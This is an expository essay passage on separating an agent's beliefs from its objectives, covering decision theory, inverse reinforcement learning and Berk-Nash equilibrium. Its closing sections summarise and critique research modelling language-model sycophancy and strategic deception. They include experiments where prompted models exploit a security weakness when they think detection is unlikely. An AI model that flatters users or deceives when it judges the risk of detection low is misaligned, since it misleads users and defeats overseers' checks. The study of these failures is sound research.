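$$P(s)\,U(a,s) = Q(s)\left[\frac{P(s)}{Q(s)}\,U(a,s)\right]$$

If an observer changes the probability an agent assigns to each state and rescales the utilities in that state to compensate, every act keeps its expected utility, so the agent's choices stay the same. An observer who allows utilities to vary from state to state in this way can attribute almost any credences to the agent.

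### Savage's assumption

Leonard Savage's theorem derives exactly one set of probabilities from coherent preferences, but it avoids this problem only by assuming *state-independent utility*, which means that a given result is worth the same to the agent in whichever state it occurs. If the shop's owner makes that assumption, he must conclude that his agent has a credence of 0.2, which is wrong if the agent is the optimistic one.

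Savage placed conditions on preferences that rule out some violations of the assumption. An agent must rank prizes in the same order in every state that matters to it, and if it prefers betting on one event to betting on another, it must do so whether the prize is large or small. Both shop agents meet these conditions.

The economist Robert Aumann sent Savage an example that Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, develops in several versions. Mr Smith's wife needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her. Mr Smith is a surgeon, and she wants to know what he thinks of her chances, so a decision theorist offers him bets on the outcome. In three of the versions he thinks that she is equally likely to live or die. They differ in what money would mean to him if she died:

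- If he would become cautious, so that a sum $x$ was worth only $\sqrt{x}$ to him, his bets would be inconsistent. Let him choose between a ticket that pays if she dies and one that pays on some event with probability 0.1 in which she lives. For a prize of 100 he takes the unlikely event, because 0.1 × 100 = 10 is more than 0.5 × √100 = 5. For a prize of 9 he bets on her death, because 0.5 × √9 = 1.5 is more than 0.1 × 9 = 0.9. The theorist can see that something is wrong.
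- If he would enjoy money half as much, his bets would be perfectly consistent. He would value a bet on her survival at $0.5x$ and a bet on her death at $0.25x$, and the theorist would report that he put her chance of survival at two thirds.
- If money would mean nothing to him, he would never pay for a bet on her death, and the theorist would report that he was certain she would live.

Only the cautious husband's choices violate Savage's conditions. In the other two cases, the wife gets a falsely hopeful answer, and nothing in the husband's bets reveals the error.

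The inferred credence can even depend on the currency. In an example Baccelli takes from Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, the uncertain event determines an exchange rate. Suppose a euro will be worth either one dollar or two, and an agent is indifferent between winning a dollar in the first case and in the second. An observer who assumes that a dollar has the same utility in both cases concludes that the agent finds them equally likely. But the agent would rather win a euro in the case where it buys two dollars. An observer who assumes that a euro has the same utility in both cases concludes from the same preferences that the agent gives this case a probability of two thirds.

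### Evidence beyond ordinary bets

Karni, Schmeidler and Vind (1983), in *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, dropped state-independence and instead asked what the person would prefer if the states had certain hypothetical probabilities. An example from Karni and Schmeidler (1980), in *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences*, shows why this helps. A football fan must decide whether to watch a match in an open stadium or on television, and it may rain. Suppose the fan would go to the stadium only if a forecast put the chance of rain below 10%. The forecast settles the probability, so this preference depends only on the utilities. At a 10% chance the fan is indifferent, so compared with watching on television, getting wet in the stadium must lower utility nine times as much as staying dry there raises it. If the fan then sets off without having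 seen a forecast, we can infer a credence in rain of at most 0.1.

The method requires the fan's hypothetical preferences to fit the actual ones. In Karni and Schmeidler's theory, the fan must rank watching in the stadium in the rain against watching at home in sunshine, and they concede that it is hard to imagine a real choice between the two. Karni and Mongin (2000), in *On the determination of subjective probability by choices*, also found that the 1983 system does not guarantee a unique answer, because it relies on an auxiliary probability that the theorist picks arbitrarily. A version of Karni and Schmeidler's earlier system does guarantee a unique answer.

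Some real choices also help separate beliefs from objectives, if the agent can influence which state comes about. Karni and Schmeidler mention a traveller with life insurance who cancels a flight in bad weather and goes by land. This changes the odds of dying, so it reveals something about how the traveller values being alive that a bet on the weather would not. Baccelli proves that such choices can identify an agent's credences if it has enough different ways of influencing the states. The proof assumes that exerting this influence does not itself lower the agent's utility, and that any variation of utility between states is the same for every act. Baccelli concludes that if an agent maximises expected utility and cannot influence the states, its choices cannot identify its credences.

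### Every objective fits every policy

Both shop agents plan perfectly. The agent that swaps the two probabilities has the right credence and objective but makes a planning error, and it also values every bet at $0.2x + 0.8y$. A false belief, an unusual objective and a planning error can therefore produce the same choices.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows how far this problem extends. It splits an agent into a reward function $R$, which scores each action in each situation, and a *planner* $p$, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the agent's errors and biases, including false beliefs. The behaviour is described by a *policy* $\pi$, a rule that gives the agent's action in every situation, so $p(R) = \pi$. The paper is about people, whose preferences an AI might try to learn,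 but the mathematics applies to any agent.

Their first theorem is that every reward function is compatible with every policy. The one-line proof is that, for any $R$ and $\pi$, a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces $\pi$ makes the two compatible. More observation won't help, because the theorem already assumes the observer knows what the agent would do in every situation.

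Suppose the shop's agent can only order or decline. It orders when the sales forecast is strong (an 80% chance of high demand) and declines when the forecast is weak (a 20% chance). Ordering has an expected profit of 140 in the first case and −40 in the second, so the obvious reading is that the agent's objective is profit and that it plans well. The table lists this reading and four others that fit the behaviour equally well.

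| What the agent wants | Reward with a strong forecast (order, decline) | Reward with a weak forecast (order, decline) | How it plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | 140, 0 | −40, 0 | Takes the action with the higher reward |
| Loss | −140, 0 | 40, 0 | Takes the action with the lower reward |
| Nothing | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Follows a fixed rule |
| To do exactly what it does | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | Takes the action with the higher reward |
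| To avoid what it does | −1, 0 | 0, −1 | Takes the action with the lower reward |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the last three readings degenerate. The first puts everything about the agent into the planner and leaves the reward blank. The second puts everything into the reward, which gives a point for each action the agent takes, so any behaviour counts as perfectly rational. The third reverses both the planner and the reward of the second. The reading in which the agent wants a loss reverses the obvious reading in the same way. The agent wants the opposite of profit and always picks the worst option by its own objective, so the two reversals cancel out.

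All five readings predict the same orders, but they differ on what would happen if someone repaired the agent's planning. An agent that wants profit has nothing to repair, while one that wants a loss and plans backwards would start refusing good orders and accepting bad ones. The same ambiguity arises when an AI tries to help somebody whose behaviour it has observed. If it infers the wrong reward function, it will work efficiently towards something the person doesn't want.

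### Why simplicity does not help

A natural objection is that some of these readings are absurdly contrived. Scientists usually prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits their data. Armstrong and Mindermann tested this objection using *Kolmogorov complexity*, which measures a thing's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of it.

If a planner and reward function fit the policy, applying the planner to the reward produces the policy, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy. Each degenerate pair can be built from the policy with a few extra instructions, such as "ignore the reward" or "give a point for whatever the policy does". The degenerate pairs are therefore about as simple as any pair that fits the policy can be.

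The shortest program for the agent's policy may well calculate expected profits and choose the larger, rather than list everything the agent does. Someone who interprets the agent as wanting nothing can use that same program and call all of it the "planner". That interpretation can therefore be about as simple as "it wants profit", which is surprising because "it wants profit" seems much shorter than a list of everything the agent does.

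Reversing a pair adds only two minus signs, so we also cannot use simplicity to distinguish an agent that wants profit from one that wants a loss. Armstrong and Mindermann found that the problem remains with measures of complexity that count running time.

They also conjecture that the reading a sensible person would accept is more complex than the degenerate ones. They argue that a sensible account of a person must record where that person errs and by how much. In one experiment they cite, people's willingness to pay for goods shifted with the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An account that separates what people want from this bias needs such details, and the policy alone does not determine them, since different people draw the line between preference and error in different places. The argument is weaker for an agent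 that rarely errs. In the shop example, "it wants profit and takes the better action" may be about as short as any rival, but if the readings tied, the owner still could not use simplicity to choose between them.

The theorem also depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the sensible pair takes one character to write and every other pair needs a huge program. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such cases by requiring a "reasonable" language, meaning one where the few operations that build the degenerate pairs are short. This seems a mild requirement, since most languages can negate a number with a minus sign.

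### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem applies to an observer who has only the agent's policy, a description of its environment and a preference for simplicity. People who understand one another evidently also have what Armstrong and Mindermann call *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about what agents are likely to want and what counts as reasonable planning. Observation alone cannot supply these. Davidson's principle of charity is one such assumption. It rules out the interpretation that the agent wants a loss, because the agent would then be getting every decision wrong by its own standards.

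An observer may also be able to look inside the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds two kings, and the shared cards give her a full house of kings and tens. Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens, one of the 990 pairs he could have been dealt. He has nevertheless been betting with great confidence, and Alice calls.

If Alice calls because she wants the money, she has calculated the odds from the cards and expects to win. If she calls because she is in love with Bob and wants to flatter him by letting him win, she has judged from his manner that he holds the tens and expects to lose. Calling is rational in both cases, although her rewards and beliefs are exactly reversed.

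Armstrong and Mindermann then write two short programs that Alice might be running. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if the estimate is above one half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if the estimate is below one half. Someone who could read Alice's program would know which of the two she was running. This works only if a variable labelled as the chance of winning represents that chance. Labels are usually reliable in a program written by a person. A neural network has no labels, so researchers must establish what its internal signals represent before they can read beliefs from them.

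An artificial agent's training history also provides evidence about its objectives. The shop's owner may know that the developers rewarded the agent for profit throughout its training, which makes it unlikely that the agent wants to lose money. The history is much less useful for telling whether the agent wants profit or something else that earned the same rewards during training.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

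In reinforcement learning, an agent is given a reward function and learns behaviour that earns a high reward. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, an algorithm observes behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described early methods in 2000, and engineers have since used the approach to teach machines tasks whose goals are easier to demonstrate than to write down.

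These algorithms avoid the theorem by assuming a planner. The simplest assumption is that the agent always acts optimally. That still leaves some ambiguity, most of it less serious. Doubling every reward, for example, changes no choices, and watching the agent in more environments can separate many of the remaining candidates. A more forgiving assumption is *noisy rationality*, under which the agent makes mistakes at random but makes costly ones less often. The probability that it chooses an action $a$ is then

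$$P(a) = \frac{e^{\beta V(a)}}{\sum_{b} e^{\beta V(b)}}$$

where $V(a)$ is the value of the action by the agent's own objective, the sum covers all the available actions, and $\beta$ measures how reliably the agent picks the best one. At $\beta = 0$ it chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows it approaches perfect planning.

An algorithm that assumes noisy rationality works well for an agent that orders good stock nine times out of ten, but it fails for the agent that swaps its probabilities and so refuses a good order every time. Random errors would not all go the same way, so each refusal raises the probability the algorithm assigns to the agent disliking ordering. Researchers who want to infer preferences from systematic errors must specify in the algorithm what sort of errors the agent is likely to make.

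### Inferring beliefs and desires together

A different approach is to infer beliefs and desires together, as people seem to do. In *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011) showed participants animations of a student looking for lunch on a campus. Three food trucks (Korean, Lebanese and Mexican) sometimes come to campus, but there are only two parking spots, and a building hides the far one from the student. In one animation, he walks past the Korean truck until he can see the far spot, finds the Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one.

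Most observers conclude that he wanted Mexican food and thought the Mexican truck might be in the far spot. He probably walked past the Korean truck because he hoped for something better, and he turned back when he saw the Lebanese truck, so he prefers Korean food to Lebanese.

The participants rated how much the student liked each truck and what he had believed about the far spot. Baker and colleagues compared the ratings with a computer model that assumes the student plans sensibly, dislikes walking and updates his beliefs when he sees something new. The model finds the combinations of beliefs and desires that would make his path likely. Its estimates correlated with the participants' ratings at 0.90 for desires and 0.76 for beliefs. A simpler model in which the student already knew where the trucks were did much worse. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts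 in human mentalizing* (Baker et al., 2017) extended the approach to judgements about what a person has seen.

The path does not fully separate belief from desire. Suppose Mexican food is worth $M$ to the student and Korean food $K$, the extra walk costs $c$, and his credence that the Mexican truck is there is $q$. If he would otherwise return for Korean food, looking is worthwhile when

$$q(M - K) > c.$$

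If looking lowers utility by 1, a student who prefers Mexican food by 10 will look if his credence exceeds 0.1, while one who prefers it by only 2 needs a credence above 0.5. Which of these possibilities the model favours depends on the probabilities assigned to them before the student sets off. The model also assumes, reasonably, that a Mexican lunch is equally good wherever the truck is parked. This is Savage's state-independence again, which most people would grant here without noticing.

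The close match with human ratings is evidence about how people interpret one another. It doesn't show that their interpretations are correct, since the student was a cartoon with no beliefs to check.

### Explaining bad control by a wrong model

Sometimes an observer knows what the agent wants and only needs to explain why it is failing. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, assumed that a person who controls a machine badly may be acting sensibly on a wrong idea of how the machine responds. Somebody who thinks a spacecraft's engine is weaker than it is will fire it for too long, even though that would be the right length of time if the engine were as weak as they think.

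They tested the idea in simulations and on 12 people who played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to bring a spacecraft down safely. The players often crashed. From their play, an algorithm estimated the game physics under which their commands would have been close to optimal. It then replaced each command with one that would produce, in the real game, the movement the player appeared to expect. With this help, the players landed more often and crashed less.

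The improvement supports the diagnosis, because a translation based on beliefs that the players did not have would probably have made their control worse. But it isn't conclusive, because the software might also have corrected slow reactions or clumsy fingers, which can look like a belief that the game runs more slowly than it does. Reddy and colleagues could infer the players' beliefs only because they took the goals of the training tasks as known and assumed that the players planned almost optimally. If a player had been crashing on purpose, the algorithm would have attributed the crashes to false beliefs about the game's physics.

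### When the assumed planner is slightly wrong

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate worked out how far an agent may depart from the standard assumptions about its planner, including perfect optimality and noisy rationality, before an algorithm draws wrong conclusions about its reward. Some departures are harmless. For instance, an algorithm that assumes noisy rationality with the wrong value of $\beta$ can still recover the right preferences. But in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they measured the errors in the inferred reward and concluded that even very mild mistakes about the planner can make them very large.

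A small error about an agent's *discount factor*, the number it multiplies a reward by for each step of delay, can lead to a large error about what the agent values. Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 is indifferent between 1 unit of reward now and a prize 100 steps later. The delay reduces the prize to 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37 of its value, so the prize must be worth about 2.7 units to the agent. An observer who assumes a factor of 0.999 will calculate 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90 and conclude that the prize is worth only about 1.1 units. The observer is wrong about the discount factor by less than 1%, but underestimates the prize's value by more than half.

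### Predicting a competent agent somewhere new

Behaviour leaves questions about an agent unanswered even when the observer knows its objective and the agent plans perfectly. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume both of these, and also that the agent's beliefs about the effects of its actions are correct in the environment where the observer watches it, a condition they call *grounding*. They then ask what the observer can predict about the agent in a new environment.

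One of their examples is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. Two fifths of the patients have good blood pressure. All of them do well on A, and half do well on B. The AI must now treat patients who also take a drug that gives everyone good blood pressure. Nobody has seen how the other three fifths would respond to either treatment once their blood pressure is corrected. A could therefore work for between two fifths and all of the patients, and B for between one fifth and four fifths.

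Bellot and colleagues construct two models of the world that both perfectly fit everything the AI has observed. In one, A succeeds with four fifths of the patients on the new drug and B with one fifth. In the other, A succeeds with two fifths and B with four fifths. An AI that wants its patients to do well will choose A if it has learned the first model and B if it has learned the second, but its past behaviour doesn't show which one it has learned.

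Their first theorem gives the exact condition under which an observer can rule a choice out. In this simple setting, the worst one treatment could do must be better than the best the other could do. Suppose instead that 90% of patients already had good blood pressure, and that 80% of all patients had good blood pressure and did well on A, against 50% on B. The remaining 10%, whose results are unknown, could raise B to at most 60%, which is below A's minimum of 80%, so the observer could be sure the AI would not choose B. Predictions are safer when the new situation resembles what was already common.

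More varied behaviour can reveal much more about an agent's beliefs. *General agents contain world models* (2025) describes an algorithm that recovers an agent's model of its environment, with a bounded error, from its choices under many different goals. The agent need not plan perfectly, but its behaviour must be highly consistent with its model. The goals work rather like bets. An experimenter could ask the shop's agent to aim for one of two results over 100 similar weeks, either high demand in at most $r$ weeks or high demand in more than $r$. If the agent cannot influence demand, it will switch from the second result to the first when $r$ reaches about 80 if its credence in high demand is 0.8, or about 20 if its credence is 0.2.

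This separates the optimistic agent from the pessimistic one only if both adopt the goal they are given, so that success counts equally whether demand is high or low. If the optimistic agent still cared more about what happens in a slump, its switching point would again reflect both its beliefs and its objectives.

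## False beliefs about how the world works

How easily an agent's false belief can be corrected depends on how the agent came to hold it. When the shop's agent declined a good order because it had read last year's sales file, the owner could correct the belief by supplying the current file. Other false beliefs are harder to correct, and some persist however much evidence the agent sees.

### Missing, corrupted and misread information

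Suppose a new agent has no sales figures and starts with a credence of 0.25 that demand is high. Declining the order is subjectively rational, and a year of sales figures would correct the belief. But if the agent can learn about demand only by stocking the product, it may decline, learn nothing and decline again next week. An agent that looks ahead might order a few times as an experiment, if it expects the information to be worth more than the 25 it expects to lose on each order.

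Corrupted observations can be worse than none. Suppose the till records three out of four high-demand weeks as low, so that a true high-demand rate of 0.8 appears as 0.2. An agent that trusts the till is rational to decline given its beliefs, and each additional week of records makes it more confident in the wrong figure. More data helps only if it comes from another source, such as a stock count.

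An agent can also draw the wrong conclusion from good data, as AlphaGo did when it misjudged a position it could see in full. Suppose the shop's agent has years of accurate records but looks only at last week, setting its credence in high demand at 0.9 if demand was high and 0.1 if it was low. It will decline the order about one week in five. Each refusal is rational given the agent's credence that week, although the full records supported a credence of 0.8. Longer records won't help, because the agent ignores everything before last week. A one-off mistake in reading the records is easier to fix, since the agent probably won't repeat it.

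Finally, the agent may have a *misspecified model*, a set of hypotheses that does not contain the truth. Suppose it assumes the product is a niche item and considers only chances of high demand between 0.1 and 0.3. It reads the right file, reasons from it correctly and settles on 0.3, the hypothesis closest to the figures. Ordering seems to be worth 300 × 0.3 − 100 = −10, so the agent declines, which is again rational given its credence. More data only makes it more confident in 0.3. The agent that trusts a faulty till has this problem too, because all its hypotheses assume that the till works.

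### Learning when every hypothesis is false

The statistician Robert Berk showed in 1966 that an agent can update its credences correctly and still become certain of something false, if it ruled out the truth from the start. Esponda and Pouzo illustrate his result with a fair coin in *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026). The agent thinks that the chance of heads must be 0.25, 0.3, 0.6 or 0.9. As the flips accumulate, it becomes certain that the chance is 0.6.

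The agent ends up with the hypothesis that has the smallest *Kullback–Leibler divergence* from the truth. If $Q(y)$ is the true probability of an outcome $y$ and $Q_\theta(y)$ is its probability under hypothesis $\theta$, the divergence is

$$K(\theta) = \sum_{y} Q(y)\,\log\frac{Q(y)}{Q_\theta(y)}.$$

This is how strongly each observation, on average, supports the truth over the hypothesis. For the fair coin, it is about 0.020 when the hypothesis is that the probability of heads is 0.6, and 0.087 when it is 0.3. The difference of 0.067 per flip adds up to about 6.7 over 100 flips, so if half of them are heads, the evidence favours 0.6 over 0.3 by a factor of $e^{6.7}$, or about 800.

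Suppose a coin is fair, but the agent considers only two hypotheses, that the chance of heads is 0.25 or that it is 0.75. Both fit the coin equally well. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.75 by three and each tail divides them by three, so the odds wander up and down without limit. The agent becomes almost certain of one hypothesis, then of the other, and never settles. These reversals follow from correct updates, though an observer might well take them for bad reasoning.

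### How acting on a false belief can preserve it

An agent that acts on its beliefs, unlike one that only watches a coin, helps determine the data it sees, and that data may then confirm its beliefs. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, analyse a case based on a story by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. An instructor watches a student perform, praises or criticises him, and watches him perform again. The two performances are independent draws from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so her comments have no effect. But she assumes that the second performance will match the first, apart from noise and the effect of her comments.

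Suppose she starts by criticising below-average performances and praising the rest. The performances she criticises average 0.8 below the mean, and the ones that follow average the mean itself, so students seem to improve by 0.8 after criticism. For the same reason, they seem to get worse by 0.8 after praise. She concludes that criticising a student instead of praising him raises his next performance by 1.6.

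Her reluctance to criticise good work is 1.8 times the amount by which the performance exceeds the mean. A benefit of 1.6 outweighs this reluctance for any performance less than about 0.9 above the mean, so she starts to criticise those as well. The performances that follow also tend to get worse or better for reasons unconnected with her, and she misreads the pattern again. She ends up criticising every performance up to one standard deviation above the mean, which is about 84% of them.

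Her mistake lies in the hypotheses she considers. An instructor who considered that performances might return to the average would learn from the same students that her comments had no effect. Experiments would help the first instructor only for a while. If she tossed a coin to decide between praise and criticism, she would see no difference in their effects and conclude, correctly, that her comments did nothing. She would then go back to honest comments, which would in time produce the misleading pattern again. The shop agent that had never stocked the product, by contrast, could permanently correct its belief by stocking it for long enough.

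### Berk-Nash equilibrium

The instructor has reached what Esponda and Pouzo call a *Berk-Nash equilibrium*, a pattern of behaviour that is optimal given the beliefs that best fit the data this behaviour produces. To define it, let $\pi(a)$ be the share of the time the agent takes act $a$. Let $Q(y \mid a)$ be the true probability that act $a$ leads to result $y$, and $Q_\theta(y \mid a)$ the probability under hypothesis $\theta$.

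The agent first learns from the results of its acts. The hypotheses that fit best are those that minimise the divergence, with each act weighted by how often the agent takes it:

$$\Theta^*(\pi) = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{a} \pi(a) \sum_{y} Q(y \mid a)\,\log\frac{Q(y \mid a)}{Q_\theta(y \mid a)}$$

The agent then chooses. If $\mu(\theta)$ is its credence in each hypothesis and $u(a,y)$ is the utility of getting result $y$ from act $a$, its best acts are

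$$B(\mu) = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{\theta} \mu(\theta) \sum_{y} Q_\theta(y \mid a)\,u(a,y).$$

The behaviour $\pi$ is a Berk-Nash equilibrium if some belief $\mu$ gives weight only to hypotheses in $\Theta^*(\pi)$ and makes every act that $\pi$ uses optimal. A Nash equilibrium, the standard concept in game theory, requires the agent's beliefs to be correct, not just the best available. An act that the agent never takes has zero weight in the first formula, so the data don't restrict what the agent believes about it. The definition of Berk-Nash equilibrium therefore also covers an agent that is stuck because it lacks information.

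Esponda and Pouzo proved that if an agent's behaviour converges, it converges to a Berk-Nash equilibrium, which may involve switching between actions. In one of their examples, a seller can charge 2 or 10. On average it sells 34 units at the low price and 2 at the high price, for revenues of 68 and 20, so it should always charge 2. It switches between the two prices because it assumes that sales fall in a straight line as the price rises, and every line it considers is too flat to fit both sales figures.

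When the seller keeps charging 2, the only demand line that fits its sales predicts 10 sales at a price of 10, for a revenue of 100. So it tries the high price, sells 2 units and returns to the low one. In equilibrium it charges 10 in one period out of 36 and expects a revenue of about 67 from either price. An observer would see a seller that occasionally switches from a good price to one that brings in 48 less, for no apparent reason, and never learns to stop.

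*A Mathematical Programming Approach to Computing and Learning Berk--Nash Equilibria* (2026) extends the concept to reinforcement learning problems, where an agent's actions also affect the situations it faces later. It proves that, under suitable conditions, an equilibrium exists for these problems too.

### Rationalizable acts

It is often hard to prove that a learner's behaviour converges, and sometimes it doesn't. Esponda and Pouzo (2025), in *Berk-Nash Rationalizability*, therefore ask a question that is easier to answer, which is what the agent could still be doing in the long run. For any set of acts $S$, they collect all the acts that the agent could justify using data from $S$. In symbols, this *best-response operator* is

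$$\Gamma(S) = \{a : a \in B(\mu) \text{ for some } \mu \text{ on } \Theta^*(\pi) \text{ and some } \pi \text{ on } S\}.$$

We start with all the acts and remove any that are not in $\Gamma$ of the whole set. This also removes the data those acts would have produced, so some of the remaining acts may no longer be optimal under any belief that fits the data. We repeat the step until there are no more acts to remove. The remaining acts are *Berk-Nash rationalizable*. They form the largest set in which each act is optimal under some belief that fits data from the set.

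Every act that a learner takes infinitely often is rationalizable. If only one act is rationalizable, the learner must therefore eventually settle on it. But the converse of the theorem is false, because a learner may eventually stop taking a rationalizable act.

### A theory of sycophancy

*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) applies these concepts to language models. It argues that sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong), hallucination (stating falsehoods with confidence) and strategic deception are rational responses to a misspecified model of the world rather than errors.

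In one account of sycophancy, a user says something false and an assistant either agrees or corrects the user. The user approves of agreement with probability $s$ and of correction with probability $h$. The assistant wants only approval. It assumes that if agreement wins approval with probability $\theta$, correction wins it with probability $1-\theta$. This assumption is accurate only if $s + h = 1$, because it excludes users who would approve of both responses or neither.

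If the assistant agrees in a share $x$ of cases, the value of $\theta$ that best fits its experience is

$$\theta^* = xs + (1-x)(1-h),$$

and it prefers to agree whenever $\theta^*$ is above 0.5. Suppose agreement wins approval 60% of the time and correction 90% of the time. An assistant that always agrees learns that $\theta^* = 0.6$. It infers that correction would win approval only 40% of the time, and so keeps agreeing. An assistant that always corrects learns that $\theta^* = 0.1$ and keeps correcting. The tipping point is at $x = 0.8$, so an assistant that starts out agreeing in more than four cases out of five will get stuck with the worse policy.

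The table compares this assistant with one that knows both approval rates.

| Agreement wins approval | Correction wins approval | Assistant with the misspecified model | Assistant that knows both rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than half the time | More than half the time | Corrects | Corrects |
| More than half the time | Less than half the time | Agrees | Agrees |
| More than half the time | More than half the time | Can get stuck on either | Does whichever wins more approval |
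| Less than half the time | Less than half the time | Keeps switching | Does whichever wins more approval |

In the last case, the assistant keeps switching between agreeing and correcting because both mostly fail, and it takes each failure as evidence that the other would succeed. This case has no equilibrium in which the assistant always does the same thing. Xu and colleagues say that it has no equilibrium, but if the approval rates are 20% for agreement and 40% for correction, there is a Berk-Nash equilibrium in which the assistant agrees a quarter of the time.

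They conclude that to rule out sycophancy, correction must win approval more than half the time and agreement less than half the time, so rewarding honesty more than sycophancy is not enough. They explain hallucination with the same equations, replacing agreement with a fluent falsehood and correction with a less polished truth.

### A theory of deception

In their account of strategic deception, the agent knows what every result is worth to it but may be wrong about the risk of detection. Honesty has a certain payoff $V_H$. Deception has a higher payoff $V_S$ if nobody detects it and a lower payoff $V_F$ if somebody does. The agent is indifferent between the two when its credence in detection is

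$$p^* = \frac{V_S - V_H}{V_S - V_F}.$$

Suppose honesty is worth 0, undetected deception gains 1 and detected deception loses 4. Then $p^* = 1/5 = 0.2$, and deception pays only for an agent whose credence in detection is lower than that. Suppose also that the true detection rate is 0.5, so that each deception loses 1.5 on average. What the agent does in the long run depends on which detection rates it considers possible:

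- If its hypotheses run from 0.01 to 0.1, it always deceives. The more often it meets with detection, the surer it becomes that the rate is 0.1, the highest it can conceive of. At that rate, deception still seems to gain 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.5.
- If its hypotheses run from 0.1 to 0.6, honesty is an equilibrium but deception is also rationalizable. An agent that deceives often will learn the true rate and stop. An honest agent gets no evidence about detection, so nothing in its experience rules out the hypothesis of 0.1, which would justify trying deception.
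- If its hypotheses run from 0.3 to 0.9, it is always honest. It would be honest even if the true detection rate were zero.

Honesty in the second case seems less brittle than Xu and colleagues suggest, at least for an agent that remembers everything. Each deception teaches the agent something about the detection rate. If it deceived infinitely often, it would learn that the rate is 0.5, and deception would stop looking worthwhile. Deception is therefore rationalizable here, but the agent can deceive only a finite number of times. The second agent lacks information, but its model is not misspecified, because its hypotheses include the truth.

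The first agent's belief about detection doesn't respond to evidence, so making detection more likely won't stop it. Xu and colleagues go further and claim that deception depends on the agent's range of beliefs, not on the size of the penalties. Their formula contradicts this, because the threshold depends partly on the penalty. If the agent loses 10 instead of 4 when its deception is detected, the threshold falls to 1/11, or about 0.09. An agent that has settled on a detection rate of 0.1 will then expect a payoff of 0.9 − 1 = −0.1 from deceiving, so it will stop.

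### Two experiments on language models

Xu and colleagues tested both accounts on six language models: Qwen2.5-72B, Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 Nano. Each prompt listed the model's ten most recent choices and their results, so that the model could adjust its behaviour without any training. The experiments consisted of more than 30,000 trials and 1.5 million interactions.

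In the sycophancy experiment, a user made a false claim, such as that the earth is flat, and the model could agree or correct the user. The experimenters instructed the model to maximise a "User Satisfaction Score" of 0 or 1 and to check the history for what had earned a reward. They tested 100 combinations of the two approval rates, with ten 50-step runs for each, and measured behaviour over the last fifth of each run.

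The results broadly matched the theory. When correction usually won approval and agreement usually didn't, the median rate of agreement was close to zero in all six models. In the opposite case, the models nearly always agreed. When both acts usually won approval, the results varied widely from run to run, and in some runs the models kept agreeing. The models switched between the two acts most often when both usually failed to win approval.

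But a model could produce a similar pattern by following a much simpler rule, which is to repeat an act that has just won approval and otherwise switch to the other act. If both approval rates are 10%, it switches after 90% of its answers. If both are 90%, it switches after only 10%, so it will often give the same answer throughout the last ten steps, and that answer will vary between runs. If agreement wins approval 90% of the time and correction 10%, it agrees 90% of the time. A model can follow this rule without believing that the approval rates for agreement and correction must add up to 1.

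An agent that estimates the approval rates for agreement and correction separately could also get stuck on agreement. If agreement wins approval 60% of the time and the agent guesses that correction would win it 50% of the time, it has no reason to try correction, even if the true rate for correction is 90%. Trying correction a few times would give the agent the information it lacks.

A different history could distinguish these explanations. Suppose the prompt lists 90 agreements, 54 of which were approved, and 10 corrections, 9 of which were approved. An agent with the misspecified model counts the 54 approved agreements and the 1 disapproved correction as evidence for agreement, for a total of 55 cases out of 100, so it agrees. An agent that tracks the two approval rates separately compares 60% for agreements with 90% for corrections, so it corrects the user. An agent that follows the simple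 rule looks only at the last result.

In the deception experiment, a model could report a security weakness for a guaranteed 10 points or exploit it, which gained 100 points if undetected and lost 100 if detected. Exploiting it therefore had the higher expected score only when the probability of detection was below (100 − 10)/(100 + 100) = 0.45. Xu and colleagues varied the true detection rate from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and used three prompts to create agents with different beliefs. They again ran each setting ten times for 50 steps.

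The overconfident agent's prompt cast the model as a hacker who puts the risk below 10%. Models with this prompt exploited the weakness almost every time, even when detection was certain. The pessimistic agent's prompt described a cautious security researcher who puts the risk above 90%, and models with this prompt almost never exploited the weakness, even when there was no risk. A third prompt told the model to estimate the risk from the results but keep its estimate between 10% and 60%. Models with this prompt exploited the weakness less as detection became more likely, but often did not stop completely above the threshold, possibly because each failure dropped out of the prompt after ten steps.

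### Whether the models held the beliefs

The theory predicts the behaviour in the deception experiment for agents with those beliefs, but we would also expect it from models that follow instructions. The overconfident prompt told the model to "rarely update this belief, even after failures". When detection was certain, a model that kept exploiting the weakness had ten consecutive failures in its context, which would have a probability of one in ten billion if the risk were really 10%. Its persistence is good evidence that it followed the prompt but poor evidence that it thought the risk was low. Summerfield and colleagues made a similar complaint about models that gave wrong answers after researchers had told them to.

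The prompts also changed the model's objectives and role, as well as its beliefs. The pessimistic prompt made safety the highest priority, so the model might have left the weakness alone whatever it thought of the risk. A hacker and a researcher also have different ideas about what to do with a security weakness. A cleaner experiment would change only the stated risk, then ask the model to bet on whether an exploit would be detected, in a setting where it had nothing to gain from one.

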